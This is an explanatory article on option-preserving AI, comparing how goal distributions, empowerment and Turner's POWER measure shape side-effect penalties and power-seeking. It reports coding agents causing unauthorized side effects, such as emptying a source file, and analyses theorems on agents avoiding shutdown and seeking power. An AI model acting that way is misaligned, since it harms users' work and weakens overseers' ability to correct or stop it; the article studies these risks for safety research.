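# How the Assumed Distribution of Goals Shapes Option-Preserving AI

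## Keeping options open, and for which goals

In AI safety, an option-preserving agent is one whose designers reward it for keeping many future outcomes attainable, or penalize it for putting them out of reach. The aim is to avoid side effects, which are changes to the world that a task did not require and that the designer would not want. A robot told to carry a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way, because its instructions cover only the box. No designer can list everything in the room that the robot should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, relate this difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to state everything that an action does not change. Option preservation replaces the list with a general rule that the agent should finish the task and leave as much as possible still doable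 afterwards.

Whether an action preserves options depends on the goal. Breaking a vase hinders someone who wants to arrange flowers but not someone who wants to sit at the desk. To measure options, a designer therefore has to pick a set of hypothetical goals and give each one a weight. This weighted set, called the goal distribution or the prior over goals, determines which actions count as harmless.

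Side effects remain common in capable systems. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarm-Bench*, gave 150 programming tasks to frontier coding agents, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5. The agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the particular harm that the test looked for. In one task, the user wanted a script that merges one file into another and can run twice without merging the same text again. The agent met the second condition by emptying the source file. Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which weaker agents had already caused the harm, so the 37% does not show how often agents avoid harm in everyday work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a lower rate of side effects. Across 201 office tasks and 11 models, 15.2% of runs included a change that the user had not authorized. Much of that came from ambiguous requests. When the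 request was clear, 4.1% of the runs that met the user's goal included an unauthorized change.

Both benchmarks depend on preparation for each task, with a harm test in one and a list of permitted changes in the other. That is feasible for 200 tasks, but option preservation is meant for all the tasks without such preparation.

### Why an uncertain designer would want this

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes specifying objectives as a repeated game. The designers give the agent an objective, the agent pursues it, and the designers correct it when they notice something wrong. The agent then pursues the new version. The first version can be bad without doing much lasting harm, as long as the agent has not destroyed something a later version needs. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place wastes a few minutes, but if it breaks expensive equipment,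 correcting its objective will not undo the damage. Because the designers do not yet know which correction they will make, they have a reason to want the robot to remain able to pursue many possible objectives.

This protects the right objective if abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together, as they tend to do. For example, damaged equipment sets back every product that needs it, and a robot in pieces can't perform any task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that an action with large effects across many auxiliary objectives likely has a large effect on the true one. This generalization can fail for some environments and sets of goals. Alexander Turner told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021) that he had only intuitions about why it should hold when he was writing the 2019 paper.

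The argument also depends on someone being able to correct the agent. Without correction, the agent remains able to do the right thing but keeps doing the wrong one, a limitation Turner accepted in the interview. A general preference for open options also gives little guidance when the agent must choose quickly and the right choice depends on the true goal. Turner's example is an environment shaped like a branching tree, where the agent cannot stand still and every step forward closes off some branches.

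### States, rewards and values

The proposals share the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical reward. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to another state, possibly partly by chance. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent tries to accumulate. A goal here is a reward function, so "be at the desk" becomes 1 at the desk and 0 everywhere else.

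Later rewards usually count for less. The agent multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps away is worth about 0.73 now. Krakovna and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the task continues for another step, which leads to the same calculation.

The optimal value of a goal g from a state s, also called its attainable utility, is the most discounted reward that the agent can expect from s if it pursues g as well as possible:

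V*_g(s) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected sum R_g(s₀) + γR_g(s₁) + γ²R_g(s₂) + …, starting from s₀ = s

In a deterministic world, if a goal gives a reward of 1 on arrival and then ends, its optimal value is γ^n, where n is the number of steps on the shortest route. With γ = 0.9, the value is 1 if the agent is already there, 0.9 from one step away, and 0 if no route exists. Optimal value can serve as a measure of an option because it measures what the agent could get, even if the agent never pursues the goal.

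Another ingredient is the baseline, the default course of events against which the designer compares the agent's effects. This is usually what would happen if the agent did nothing. An agent rewarded for keeping options open has a reason to stop the world from changing on its own. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person eating a meal. Once the food is gone, no future task can involve it, so the agent gains by taking the plate away. This is interference, which means stopping something that would have happened by default only to keep more goals attainable. With a suitable baseline, the agent gets no credit for saving options that would have disappeared anyway.

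The baseline need not be a good outcome. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this literature uses it as a reference point for measuring impact, which is separate from performance. It is also unclear why inaction is the right reference point. Turner's partial answer on AXRP was that a machine that does nothing usually stays available for whatever its designers want next.

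### The general score, and a vase

With these pieces, the simplest measure of how open a state leaves the future is a weighted average:

Score(s) = Σ_g D(g) · V*_g(s)

Here D(g) is the weight on goal g, and the weights add up to 1. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls this quantity average optimal value. The same sum is the core of Krakovna and colleagues' proposed bonus, with one goal for every possible state and all goals weighted equally.

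An invented example shows how much D matters. A vase of flowers stands on the floor between a robot and a desk. The robot can reach the desk in two steps by going through the vase or in three by going around it. The example compares the two routes after two steps, with γ = 0.9 and three goals, each worth 1 on arrival: be at the desk, have flowers in the vase, and have the floor clear of anything standing on it.

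| Goal | After walking through | After walking around |
|---|---|---|
| Be at the desk | 1 | 0.9 |
| Flowers in the vase | 0 | 1 |
| Floor clear | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.67 | 0.93 |

On the longer route, the robot is still one step from the desk and could lift the vase off the floor in one step. The shorter route has already brought it to the desk, but the vase is broken, and no sequence of actions will put flowers in it again. With equal weights, the longer route is clearly better.

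Suppose the flower goal has weight w, and the other two goals share the remaining 1 − w in any proportion. Walking through scores 1 − w, while walking around scores w + 0.9(1 − w), or 0.9 + 0.1w. Walking around therefore scores higher when w exceeds 1/11, about 0.09. Below that weight, the robot breaks the vase, even though the formula and the room are the same. The threshold is lower for a more patient robot. At γ = 0.99, the detour reduces the score on the other two goals by 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the threshold drops to 1/101.

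Some distributions give much worse results than this. Turner, Smith and colleagues note that if a distribution puts all its weight on the goal of being in a dead-end state, which the agent can never leave, then that state counts as the most powerful one.

### Four choices inside the score

An optimal value depends on the actions available to a particular agent, so the designer has to decide whose goals to count. Most of the early proposals count the robot's. Filan objected in the interview that this seems to measure the wrong loss, because the trouble with a broken vase is that its owner can no longer put it on the table. Turner replied that a designer already knows the robot's possible actions, while a person's are hard to specify. And if the person can redirect the robot, what the robot can still do sets a rough lower limit on what the person can still get. But the two match only loosely.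 If the table of goals included a fourth, the vase on a shelf, its value for a robot with no arm would be 0 whether or not the vase survived. The goal would then have no effect on the comparison, though it may be the one the owner cares about.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise observes that these methods protect the agent's own options. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) instead reward a robot according to the expected returns of others who will act in the same environment after it. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) build the whole objective from goals people might have and a model of how people would actually pursue them, including their mistakes.

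Designers must also decide which goals belong in the set. Krakovna and colleagues use every state as a goal. In the 2019 experiments on conservative agency, Turner and co-authors used reward functions that assign a random number to every state. Heitzig and Potham treat a goal as a set of acceptable states, and require every state to fall within at least one. None of these rules refers to human values, but each relies on a description of the world that somebody chose, so some human judgment affects the choice of goals even when they are random. Filan gave the example of a gas. A person might care about its temperature and pressure but never about the position of each molecule, so random goals over molecules would measure the wrong thing. Turner thought that even temperature and pressure were the wrong things to measure, and that the extra goals should take the same form as the task's reward,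 which will often refer to objects.

Weighting all goals equally is still a choice of weights, because each goal's share depends on which other goals the designer has listed. Splitting one goal into many versions, for example, raises its total weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that future systems might learn the weights from human feedback.

The remaining choice is how to combine the values. An average lets gains on some goals offset losses on others, so the robot breaks the vase when w is small. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also try the worst case, the lowest value among all goals with nonzero weight. In the vase example, this is 0 if the robot breaks the vase and 0.9 if it goes around, so it goes around whenever the flowers have any weight. Another of their formulas caps each value at its level in the initial state, so the robot loses reward for making others worse off but gains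 none for making them better off.

Turner and colleagues add up the absolute changes from the baseline, so gains count as well as losses. Suppose that standing still would leave the three values at 0.81, 1 and 0.9. Walking through changes them by 0.19, 1 and 0.1, and walking around by 0.09, 0 and 0. Walking through now draws the larger penalty under any weights, even with none on the flowers, partly because it brings the robot closer to the desk. Gains are penalized because of shutdown. If the default is that the designers switch the agent off, an agent that avoids shutdown has only gained abilities, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

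Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power in bits. They raise each goal's attainability to an exponent greater than 1, preferably 2, add the results, and take the base-2 logarithm of the sum. A person who can surely attain any one of k goals therefore has log₂ k bits of power. Squaring favors reliability, because one certain goal adds 1 to the sum, while two goals at even odds add only a quarter each. Squaring the values in the table before averaging them would also raise the vase threshold, the weight that the flowers need, from 0.09 to 0.16.

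### A belief about the goal, or a measuring instrument

The weights can mean two different things, and papers in this field do not always separate them. On one reading, D is a belief, and D(g) is the probability that g is what the designer wants. This justifies taking the average, because the score is then exactly the expected return of an agent that acts now, learns the true goal afterwards and pursues it as well as possible. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues read their weights this way when they refer to the probability that a value function is another agent's real one. A belief can be mistaken, and evidence should change it. If the chance that anyone wants the flowers is truly 1 in 20, walking through scores 0.95 against 0.905 for the alternative, so on these numbers the robot is right to break the vase.

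*Conservative Agency* belongs to the other reading. Turner and co-authors do not assume that the correct reward function is in their auxiliary set, the extra goals whose values the agent should leave unchanged. They include random reward functions, which reward things nobody wants, because their values may change when something important happens. Suppose the owner of the vase doesn't care about flowers and wants to keep it as an heirloom. The table omits that goal, but the flower goal stands in for it because the same accident ruins both. Suppose instead that the owner mostly wants to keep a pale rug clean, and the rug lies along the longer route. The robot takes that route, dirties the rug, and still scores 0.93.

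The weights of an instrument should be judged by whether the score drops when people lose something they care about, which only experiments in particular environments can show. It makes little sense to ask whether the weights are true. The future-task proposal falls between an instrument and a forecast. Krakovna and colleagues motivate it with tasks that the agent may really receive next, as one would a forecast, but no one would offer a uniform distribution over every possible state as a forecast of what people will ask for. They defend such simple goals on the grounds of coverage, since an agent that leaves two vases intact can also do a later task that needs both.

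Heitzig and Potham say explicitly that their robot forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals. They contrast this with assistance games, in which a robot starts out uncertain about a person's objective and learns it through interaction. They also describe a way to connect the two approaches, in which an expected value under a prior that changes with evidence could replace the plain sum over possible goals. The speed of learning would then determine how much the system behaves like an assistant and how much like a general guardian of options. In the vase example, learning has a downside if the robot uses the simple average. In a household where no one ever touches the flowers, their weight would gradually fall below 1/11, and from then on the robot would take the short way to the desk.

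## Empowerment and the goals it assumes without naming them

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of open options that, unlike a weighted average, needs no list of goals. They wanted a general motive for robots and simulated animals, so that designers would not have to write and tune a new objective for every system. Their examples of what the motive should capture include money, rank among chimpanzees, and the number of moves open to a player in the board game Othello. Someone who doesn't yet know what to do is usually better off with more of these. They named the measure empowerment and presented it as independent of the task and of what the states mean.

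Any such score still has to count some differences between outcomes and ignore others. With empowerment, these weights are a result of the calculation, not an input, so finding them requires working through the mathematics.

### Information and capacity

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. A choice among eight equally likely possibilities has three, because three yes-or-no questions settle it. The general formula, for a random quantity S that takes the value s with probability p(s), is the entropy of S:

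H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Entropy is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely, and 0 when one of them is certain.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an observer sees a room after a robot has acted, but does not see the action, A. The observer's uncertainty about the action is H(A) before seeing the resulting state, S′, and H(A|S′) afterward. The mutual information, I(A;S′), is the difference between the two. It also equals H(S′) − H(S′|A), the uncertainty about the state minus the uncertainty that remains when the action is known. This second form is easier to compute.

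The result depends on how often the robot picks each action. A robot that always does the same thing reveals nothing, even if it could have done a great deal. Empowerment removes this dependence by taking the maximum over all possible distributions of actions:

Empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A;S′), starting from s

Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, the most information a noisy line can carry reliably. Here the action is the message sent, and the later state is the message received. For a horizon of n steps, A is a sequence of n actions, which in most work the agent fixes in advance. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, point out that the maximizing distribution is used only to score a state and does not describe what the agent will do. The agent then heads for states with high scores.

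An example from *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) shows why the maximum matters. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If it picks all actions equally often, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits. If it picks the last action half the time, the mutual information is 1 bit, as it should be for two distinct futures.

### Counting reachable states

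In a deterministic world, each action sequence leads to only one state, so H(S′|A) is 0 and the mutual information is H(S′). The agent can make all N reachable states equally likely by choosing uniformly among N sequences, one for each state. This gives H(S′) its maximum value, log₂ N, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states.

Klyubin and colleagues calculate empowerment for an agent that can step in four directions or stay put on an endless grid. It can reach 5 cells in one step (2.32 bits), 13 in two (3.70 bits), and 2n² + 2n + 1 in n steps. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, or 5.93 bits, wherever it starts. An immovable box blocks some routes and lowers empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 states, because different routes to the same cell leave the box in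 different places.

They also scored every cell of a 10-by-10 maze. With five steps, the agent could reach 11 cells from the worst position and 46 from the best. With ten steps, the high-scoring cells were mostly those with a short average distance to the rest of the maze. Such a cell is a sensible place to wait for an unknown errand, and counting every cell equally is reasonable here because the errand could lead to any of them.

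### Actions that sometimes fail

Noise changes the weights. Suppose a robot can leave a cup on a table, which always works, or try to put it on a high shelf, which works half the time and otherwise leaves the cup on the table. If the robot tries the shelf with probability q, the cup ends up there with probability q/2. Once the action is known, q bits of uncertainty remain on average, because trying the shelf leaves one bit and leaving the cup on the table leaves none. The mutual information between action and outcome is therefore h(q/2) − q, where h(x) is the entropy of an event with probability x. It peaks at q = 0.4, where it is 0.72 − 0.40 = 0.32 bits. With two reliable actions, the maximum would be 1 bit.

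For larger problems, Salge and colleagues use the standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal weights on all actions and measures how far each action's results differ from the current average mix of results. It then shifts weight toward the actions whose results differ more, and repeats. In the cup example, the first round lowers the weight of the shelf action from 0.5 to 0.46, and later rounds bring it to 0.4.

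### The implied goal distribution

If each outcome is a goal, the closest thing to a goal distribution in this calculation is the probability of each outcome under the maximizing actions. In a deterministic world, each of the N reachable states has probability 1/N, and every other state has probability 0. In the cup example, the table has probability 0.8 and the shelf has 0.2. An outcome that the agent can't produce reliably gets less weight, and an action whose results only blend those of other actions gets none.

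Empowerment depends on how distinct the outcomes of different actions are, as well as on how often the person succeeds. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with two possible goals, each of which they attain 90% of the time. Failures lead to a third outcome, and empowerment is 0.9 bits. If each failure instead produced the other goal's outcome, empowerment would drop to 0.53 bits, even though the average chance of attaining the two goals would still be 0.9.

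More importantly, empowerment's weights are not fixed like those of the weighted average. With an average, the designer chooses D once and uses it to compare states. Empowerment recomputes the distribution for each state to maximize the mutual information there. When an outcome becomes unreachable, its weight moves to the remaining outcomes. Losing any one of eight reachable states lowers the score from 3 bits to 2.81.

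The redundancy-capacity theorem, a standard result in information theory, gives the maximum another meaning. Imagine a forecaster who must announce probabilities q for the later states without knowing what the robot will do. For each action a, with outcome probabilities P_a, the forecast has a cost, which is the number of extra bits needed to describe the result compared with a forecaster who knew the action:

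D(P_a ‖ q) = Σ P_a(s′) log₂ [P_a(s′) / q(s′)]

The forecaster chooses q to make the largest of these costs as small as possible. The theorem equates that smallest worst-case cost with the capacity:

max over p(a) of I(A;S′) = min over q of max over a of D(P_a ‖ q)

For the cup, the best forecast is 80% table and 20% shelf. Its penalty is log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits if the agent leaves the cup alone and the same on average if it tries the shelf. Any other forecast raises one of the two penalties. A state therefore has high empowerment if no single forecast does well for every action the agent might take there. This is a worst case over predictions of behavior, and it offers little protection to any particular goal. A worst case over goals, like the one that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tried, falls to 0 as soon as one goal becomes impossible, while empowerment falls by only a fraction of a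 bit if many other goals remain possible.

Heitzig and Potham object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. But they prove that their own power metric is at least as large as empowerment when a perfectly rational person makes a single choice, every outcome counts as a goal, and the metric's exponent is 1 instead of 2. Under these conditions, their metric for the cup is log₂(1 + 0.5) = 0.58 bits, while empowerment is 0.32 bits.

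Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested how closely empowerment agrees with a score that rises with the person's ability to attain goals. They ranked the 50 states in each of 1,000 random environments by each score, with eight actions and five possible outcomes in every state. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.58, which means that the two scores put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order. This is moderate agreement under favorable conditions, since every outcome in the test was also a goal.

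### Sensitivity to encoding

Turner and colleagues dismiss empowerment as a measure of side effects because, they say, it is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding." They give no example, and the objection fails for some changes of encoding. Renaming actions doesn't change the capacity, and neither does adding duplicates, because the maximization can assign a duplicate zero probability. In *Empowerment*, another of their 2005 papers, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treat actions with the same effect on the agent's sensor as one "logical action".

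The objection does hold for how much a designer includes in each action. If the robot on the empty grid makes two moves per action instead of one, its one-step empowerment rises from 2.32 to 3.70 bits, although its body and surroundings are the same. Fixing the period of time instead of the number of actions would remove the discrepancy, but the designer would then have to choose the period.

Insensitivity to labels can also hide a real loss. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine rewiring an interface so that a user pursuing either of two goals gets the result meant for the other. The outcome still carries 0.9 bits of information about the user's goal, but the chance of success falls from 90% to 0. A robot that knows the new wiring can adjust and succeed as often as before, while a person who doesn't know it cannot. This difference matters for proposals to assist people through empowerment.

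The encoding of states has a larger effect. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right, since the hand movements differ but the page ends up the same. They count only the differences that the agent's own sensors detect. The choice of sensor therefore largely determines which outcomes matter, as a list of goals otherwise would. In the grid with the movable box, an agent that senses only its own position scores 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box, and has no reason to keep the box out of a corner.

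A sensor can also report too much. If it recorded every past action, all 3,125 sequences of five actions would count as different outcomes, and every position would score 11.6 bits. A very long horizon has a similar effect, because an agent that can reach every cell from every other has no reason to prefer one. Useful scores need limits on what the agent can sense and do. Salge and colleagues call the problem of an all-knowing, all-powerful agent the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", and they describe how to choose the limits as an open research question. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the formula includes this choice as a matrix that selects the parts of the state the agent seeks to control and gives the rest no weight.

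### Many trivial outcomes

Even a sensor that reports only real features of the room can put most of the weight on features nobody cares about, like the positions of the molecules in Filan's gas. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a case where a robot can give a person one of two interfaces for three steps. One is a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. The other lets the person reach any of four goals but freezes the switches.

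| | Switch board | Goal interface |
|---|---|---|
| Goals the person can attain | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Distinguishable histories | 512 | 13 |
| Empowerment over histories | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Distinguishable end states | 64 | 5 |
| Empowerment over end states | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories. At each of three steps, the person can flip one of seven switches or none, which gives 8³ = 512 histories. On the goal interface, the person can attain one of four goals at one of three times, or none, which gives 13. The table shows that the useless switchboard still scores higher when only end states count. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment would block all four goals to give the person the switches. Adding switches or steps would widen the gap without limit.

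With a fixed goal distribution, a designer could avoid this by giving the switch patterns no weight. With empowerment, the designer would have to build a sensor that ignores the switches, which requires already knowing that the switches don't matter.

### Swapping a vase for sushi

Empowerment also depends only on how many outcomes the agent can reach and how reliably, not on which ones. Krakovna and colleagues show what this means for side effects by considering a penalty on any reduction in empowerment relative to the baseline. In their example, a restaurant conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi toward a customer, who eats it by default. Suppose the agent takes the sushi off the belt and puts a vase there instead. The vase reaches the end and breaks, but the sushi survives.

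Suppose the agent can move any surviving object to eight places. By default the sushi is gone and the vase is intact, so the agent can reach eight states, which gives it 3 bits of empowerment. After the swap the vase is gone and the sushi remains, so the agent can still reach eight states. Its empowerment has not changed, so it receives no penalty for the broken vase.

Giving equal weight to each goal on a fixed list would not detect this swap. With eight goals for the vase and eight for the sushi, all equally easy while the object survives, the average is also the same before and after. A designer could detect the swap by giving the vase more weight than the sushi, or by comparing each goal with its own baseline value before adding up the differences. Neither is possible with empowerment, because it reduces all the outcomes to one number before any comparison.

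### Maximizing it or minimizing it

It isn't clear whether a cautious agent should have more empowerment or less. Krakovna and colleagues expect an agent that maximizes empowerment to avoid irreversible side effects, since these reduce the number of reachable states. But such an agent would also have a reason to interfere, and they do not see how to define a version that avoids this. Amodei and co-authors considered the opposite in 2016. According to Turner and colleagues, their idea was to limit side effects by minimizing the agent's empowerment, based on the intuition that agents with more control tend to cause larger side effects.

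Maximizing empowerment treats each reachable outcome as something a future task may call for, while minimizing empowerment treats it as damage the agent could do. Unlike maximizing, minimizing rewards a robot for smashing a vase, because an intact vase that the robot can carry around adds reachable states and a broken one does not. The robot would lower its score even further by disabling itself. The sushi swap leaves the minimizer's score unchanged, as it does the maximizer's.

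### What its defenders reply

Several arguments in Salge and Polani's *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017) bear on the later objections from 2019 and 2020. Salge and Polani propose empowerment as a secondary motive alongside a robot's main task, not as a full account of ethical behavior. Part of its appeal is that a robot can apply it without understanding words like "harm".

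They also distinguish having an option from using it. A maximizing agent may prefer to stand where it could jump off a cliff, but it will not jump if the fall would break it or leave it with a long climb back. If its footing is uncertain, it keeps some distance from the edge to avoid falling by accident. This distinction answers part of the case for minimizing, because control does no damage unless the agent uses it. The distinction is less reassuring when the agent also has a task that rewards using that control.

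Agents driven only by empowerment often behave sensibly. They have balanced simulated pendulums and a bicycle without any reward for balance, since an upright bicycle can go more ways than a fallen one. But in a dungeon game, a computer-controlled companion would not follow the player into a narrow corridor, where it would have had fewer moves. It also avoided the player's line of fire, because its model gave equal probability to everything the player might do, including shooting it. It was less inclined to flee when its model assumed that the player would not kill it.

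Salge and Polani largely concede the point about the choice of sensors. They call it a less obvious parameter of the method and write that it determines which distinctions between states count as relevant. They advise selecting the sensors "associated with capabilities worth preserving". That would solve the problem with the useless switches, and it can solve the one with the vase. If the sensor reports only the vase, the swap lowers empowerment from 3 bits to 0 and the agent receives the full penalty. But the agent could then throw away the sushi without penalty.

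## Power as average ability across reward functions

Empowerment hides its weights inside a calculation, where a designer can't easily change them. Turner and colleagues instead build their measure from an explicit distribution of reward functions. They treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so they start from average optimal value and correct two faults in it. That average credits the agent with the reward of its present state, which it can no longer influence. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because more and more future rewards enter the sum. The corrected measure, POWER, is

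POWER_D(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*_R(s) − R(s)], with R drawn from D

Here E is the average over D. The factor in front converts a discounted total into an average reward per future step. An agent that can get a reward of 1 at every future step has a discounted total of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), which gives a POWER of 1.

### Three exits and two distributions

Turner and colleagues illustrate the measure with a small graph. An agent stands at a fork with three exits, and it can't return to the fork after taking any of them. One exit leads to shutdown, a state the agent can never leave. Another leads to a room on the left with two states. The agent can stay in one of them, but if it visits the other, it has to go back on the next step. The last exit leads to a room on the right, also with two states, where the agent can stay in either.

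Suppose D gives every state an independent random reward, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. After shutdown, the agent gets the same reward forever, which averages 1/2. In the right room, it can find the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3, and keep it. In the left room, an agent in the state where it can stay can choose the better reward for the next step. On the step after that, it must be in its starting state, so its average rewards alternate between 2/3 and 1/2. At γ = 0.9, that state's POWER is 0.59.

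Now suppose a quarter of the weight moves to a single goal, which gives 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else.

| State | Independent random rewards | A quarter of the weight on shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Left room | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Right room | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Shutdown moves from last place to first, overtaking both rooms once the weight on the shutdown goal exceeds 1/7. The shape of the reward distribution matters much less. The order in the first column holds whenever each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, whether that is a bell curve or a roll of dice.

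With independent rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that can move to any of k states in one step and stay there has a POWER of k/(k + 1). That is 0.67 for two states, 0.75 for three and 0.91 for ten, so each extra option adds less than the one before. Turner and colleagues also prove that two states differ in POWER by at most 1 − γ if each can reliably reach the other in one step. At γ = 0.99, a step the agent can immediately undo therefore changes its POWER by at most 0.01. Large drops in POWER come from steps that are hard to undo, which is useful to a designer worried about side effects.

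POWER also detects some losses that empowerment misses. Empowerment over n steps depends only on the final state, so it can't distinguish between an agent that chooses its intermediate stop and final destination separately and an agent whose first choice fixes both. POWER includes the rewards along the way, so the first agent scores higher when rewards are random and independent.

POWER, like any average of optimal values, assumes that the agent finds the best plan for every goal. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. Turner and colleagues sketch a variant that averages over the plans an agent knows. In their example, five endpoints are possible, but two are very hard to find. With uniform rewards, the variant gives 1/2 to an agent that moves at random, 3/4 to one that can find three endpoints, and 5/6 to one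 that can find all five.

### What "most" reward functions favor

Turner and colleagues use a counting argument to make a general claim about power, even if the ranking of states depends on D.

Start with any reward function that makes the left room better than the right one. The right room contains a copy of the left, because it has a pair of states that the agent can use in all the same ways. It also has an extra option, which is to stay in the second state. Now swap the rewards of the two rooms, state for state. On the right, the agent can now earn whatever it used to earn on the left. On the left, it can earn only what some of the options on the right used to give. Therefore:

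new right ≥ old left > old right ≥ new left

After the swap, the right room is better. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so each function that favors the left room has its own partner that favors the right. The functions that favor the left therefore can't be in the majority.

"Most reward functions favor the right" means that in every orbit, at least as many reward functions strictly favor the right as strictly favor the left. An orbit is Turner and colleagues' term for all the versions of a reward function that result from rearranging its rewards among the states. The graph has eight states, so a function with eight different rewards has 40,320 versions. Because the extra option on the right is uniquely best for some reward functions, in at least one orbit more versions strictly favor the right than the left.

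The same definition applies to whole distributions. For any D, at least as many rearrangements of D give the right room more POWER as give it less. This is compatible with the reversal in the table, since a distribution that favors shutdown is one rearrangement among many. The count weights all rearrangements equally, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some than others.

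The argument requires an exact symmetry. The swap must exchange states in pairs, and every pattern of visits possible on the left must also be possible on the right, with the same timing. The agent must also have no other way into either room. Few realistic environments meet these conditions, and irregular chance events make them harder to meet.

Turner and colleagues prove another, more widely applicable theorem for agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. For such an agent, only the states where it can settle or cycle forever matter, not the route to them. The theorem compares two sets of these endings. One set must contain a copy of the other, and the remaining endings must share no states with either set. Shutdown is a single ending, so if the agent could instead settle in at least two other states, most reward functions make it avoid shutdown. In the video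 game Pac-Man, a player who avoids the ghosts can still reach thousands of endings instead of the single "game over" screen. Turner and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a room with a vase, where they expect optimal policies to avoid immediately breaking the vase because breaking it removes options.

The theorem is about where agents settle, and it doesn't imply that they seek POWER at every step. In one of the paper's examples, moving north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and moving northeast leads to one with 2/3. An agent that goes north can reach three endings, while one that goes northeast can reach only two of those three, but more directly. North is therefore the better move only if the ending that northeast rules out is the best, which happens for a third of random reward functions.

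### Decision rules that can be retargeted

These theorems assume perfect optimization, which no trained system achieves. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli replace this assumption with a weaker one. They imagine that Pac-Man can end with a ghost, an apple or a cherry. If the agent values these at 10, 5 and 0, it chooses the ghost. Four of the six ways to assign these values lead it to choose a fruit.

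The same counting argument applies to any decision rule whose settings can be rearranged. Turner and Tadepalli call a rule retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some rearrangement turns every setting that favors the first set into one that favors the second. If n different rearrangements do this without ever producing the same setting twice, then in each orbit at least n times as many settings favor the second set as favor the first. The rule can be very simple. One of their examples has a dial numbered 1 to 6 and chooses the ghost only at 1. A rule that always chooses the ghost isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

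The conclusion depends on whether the settings describe rewards for actions or for final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider the opening of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game with five possible first moves. Suppose every move except "down" kills the player. If rewards depend on the moves themselves, at least four times as many settings favor one of the other moves as favor "down", so the agent usually dies. If rewards depend on the final outcome, most settings favor survival, because a living player can reach more outcomes.

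Retargetability also depends on skill. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for games, never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of reward could send it elsewhere. In Turner and Tadepalli's theoretical analysis of the game, a better explorer will leave if the reward is outside, and far more game screens are possible outside than inside. They expect training methods to become more retargetable as they improve, since a useful method can teach many different tasks. They therefore expect the tendency to seek power to grow too.

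### POWER in gridworlds

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) computed POWER in small mazes. They drew each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, found the optimal policy for each sampled reward function, and averaged the results.

In a maze of 31 cells, a short-sighted agent with γ = 0.01 had the most POWER at junctions and the least at dead ends, regardless of their location in the maze. At γ = 0.99, POWER was highest in a few cells near the middle, from which no goal is very far. Turner and colleagues proved that POWER can differ by at most 0.01 between neighboring cells at this discount factor, so these peaks are only slightly higher than the cells next to them.

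Harris and Suo then added a second agent, so that one represents a person and the other an AI that learns much faster. The person first learns the best policy for each goal while the AI moves at random. The AI then learns the best response to that fixed policy. Although the two agents' goals were unrelated, the person usually had less POWER where the AI had more options. On a 3-by-3 grid, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5. The POWER correlation rose to zero only when the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2.

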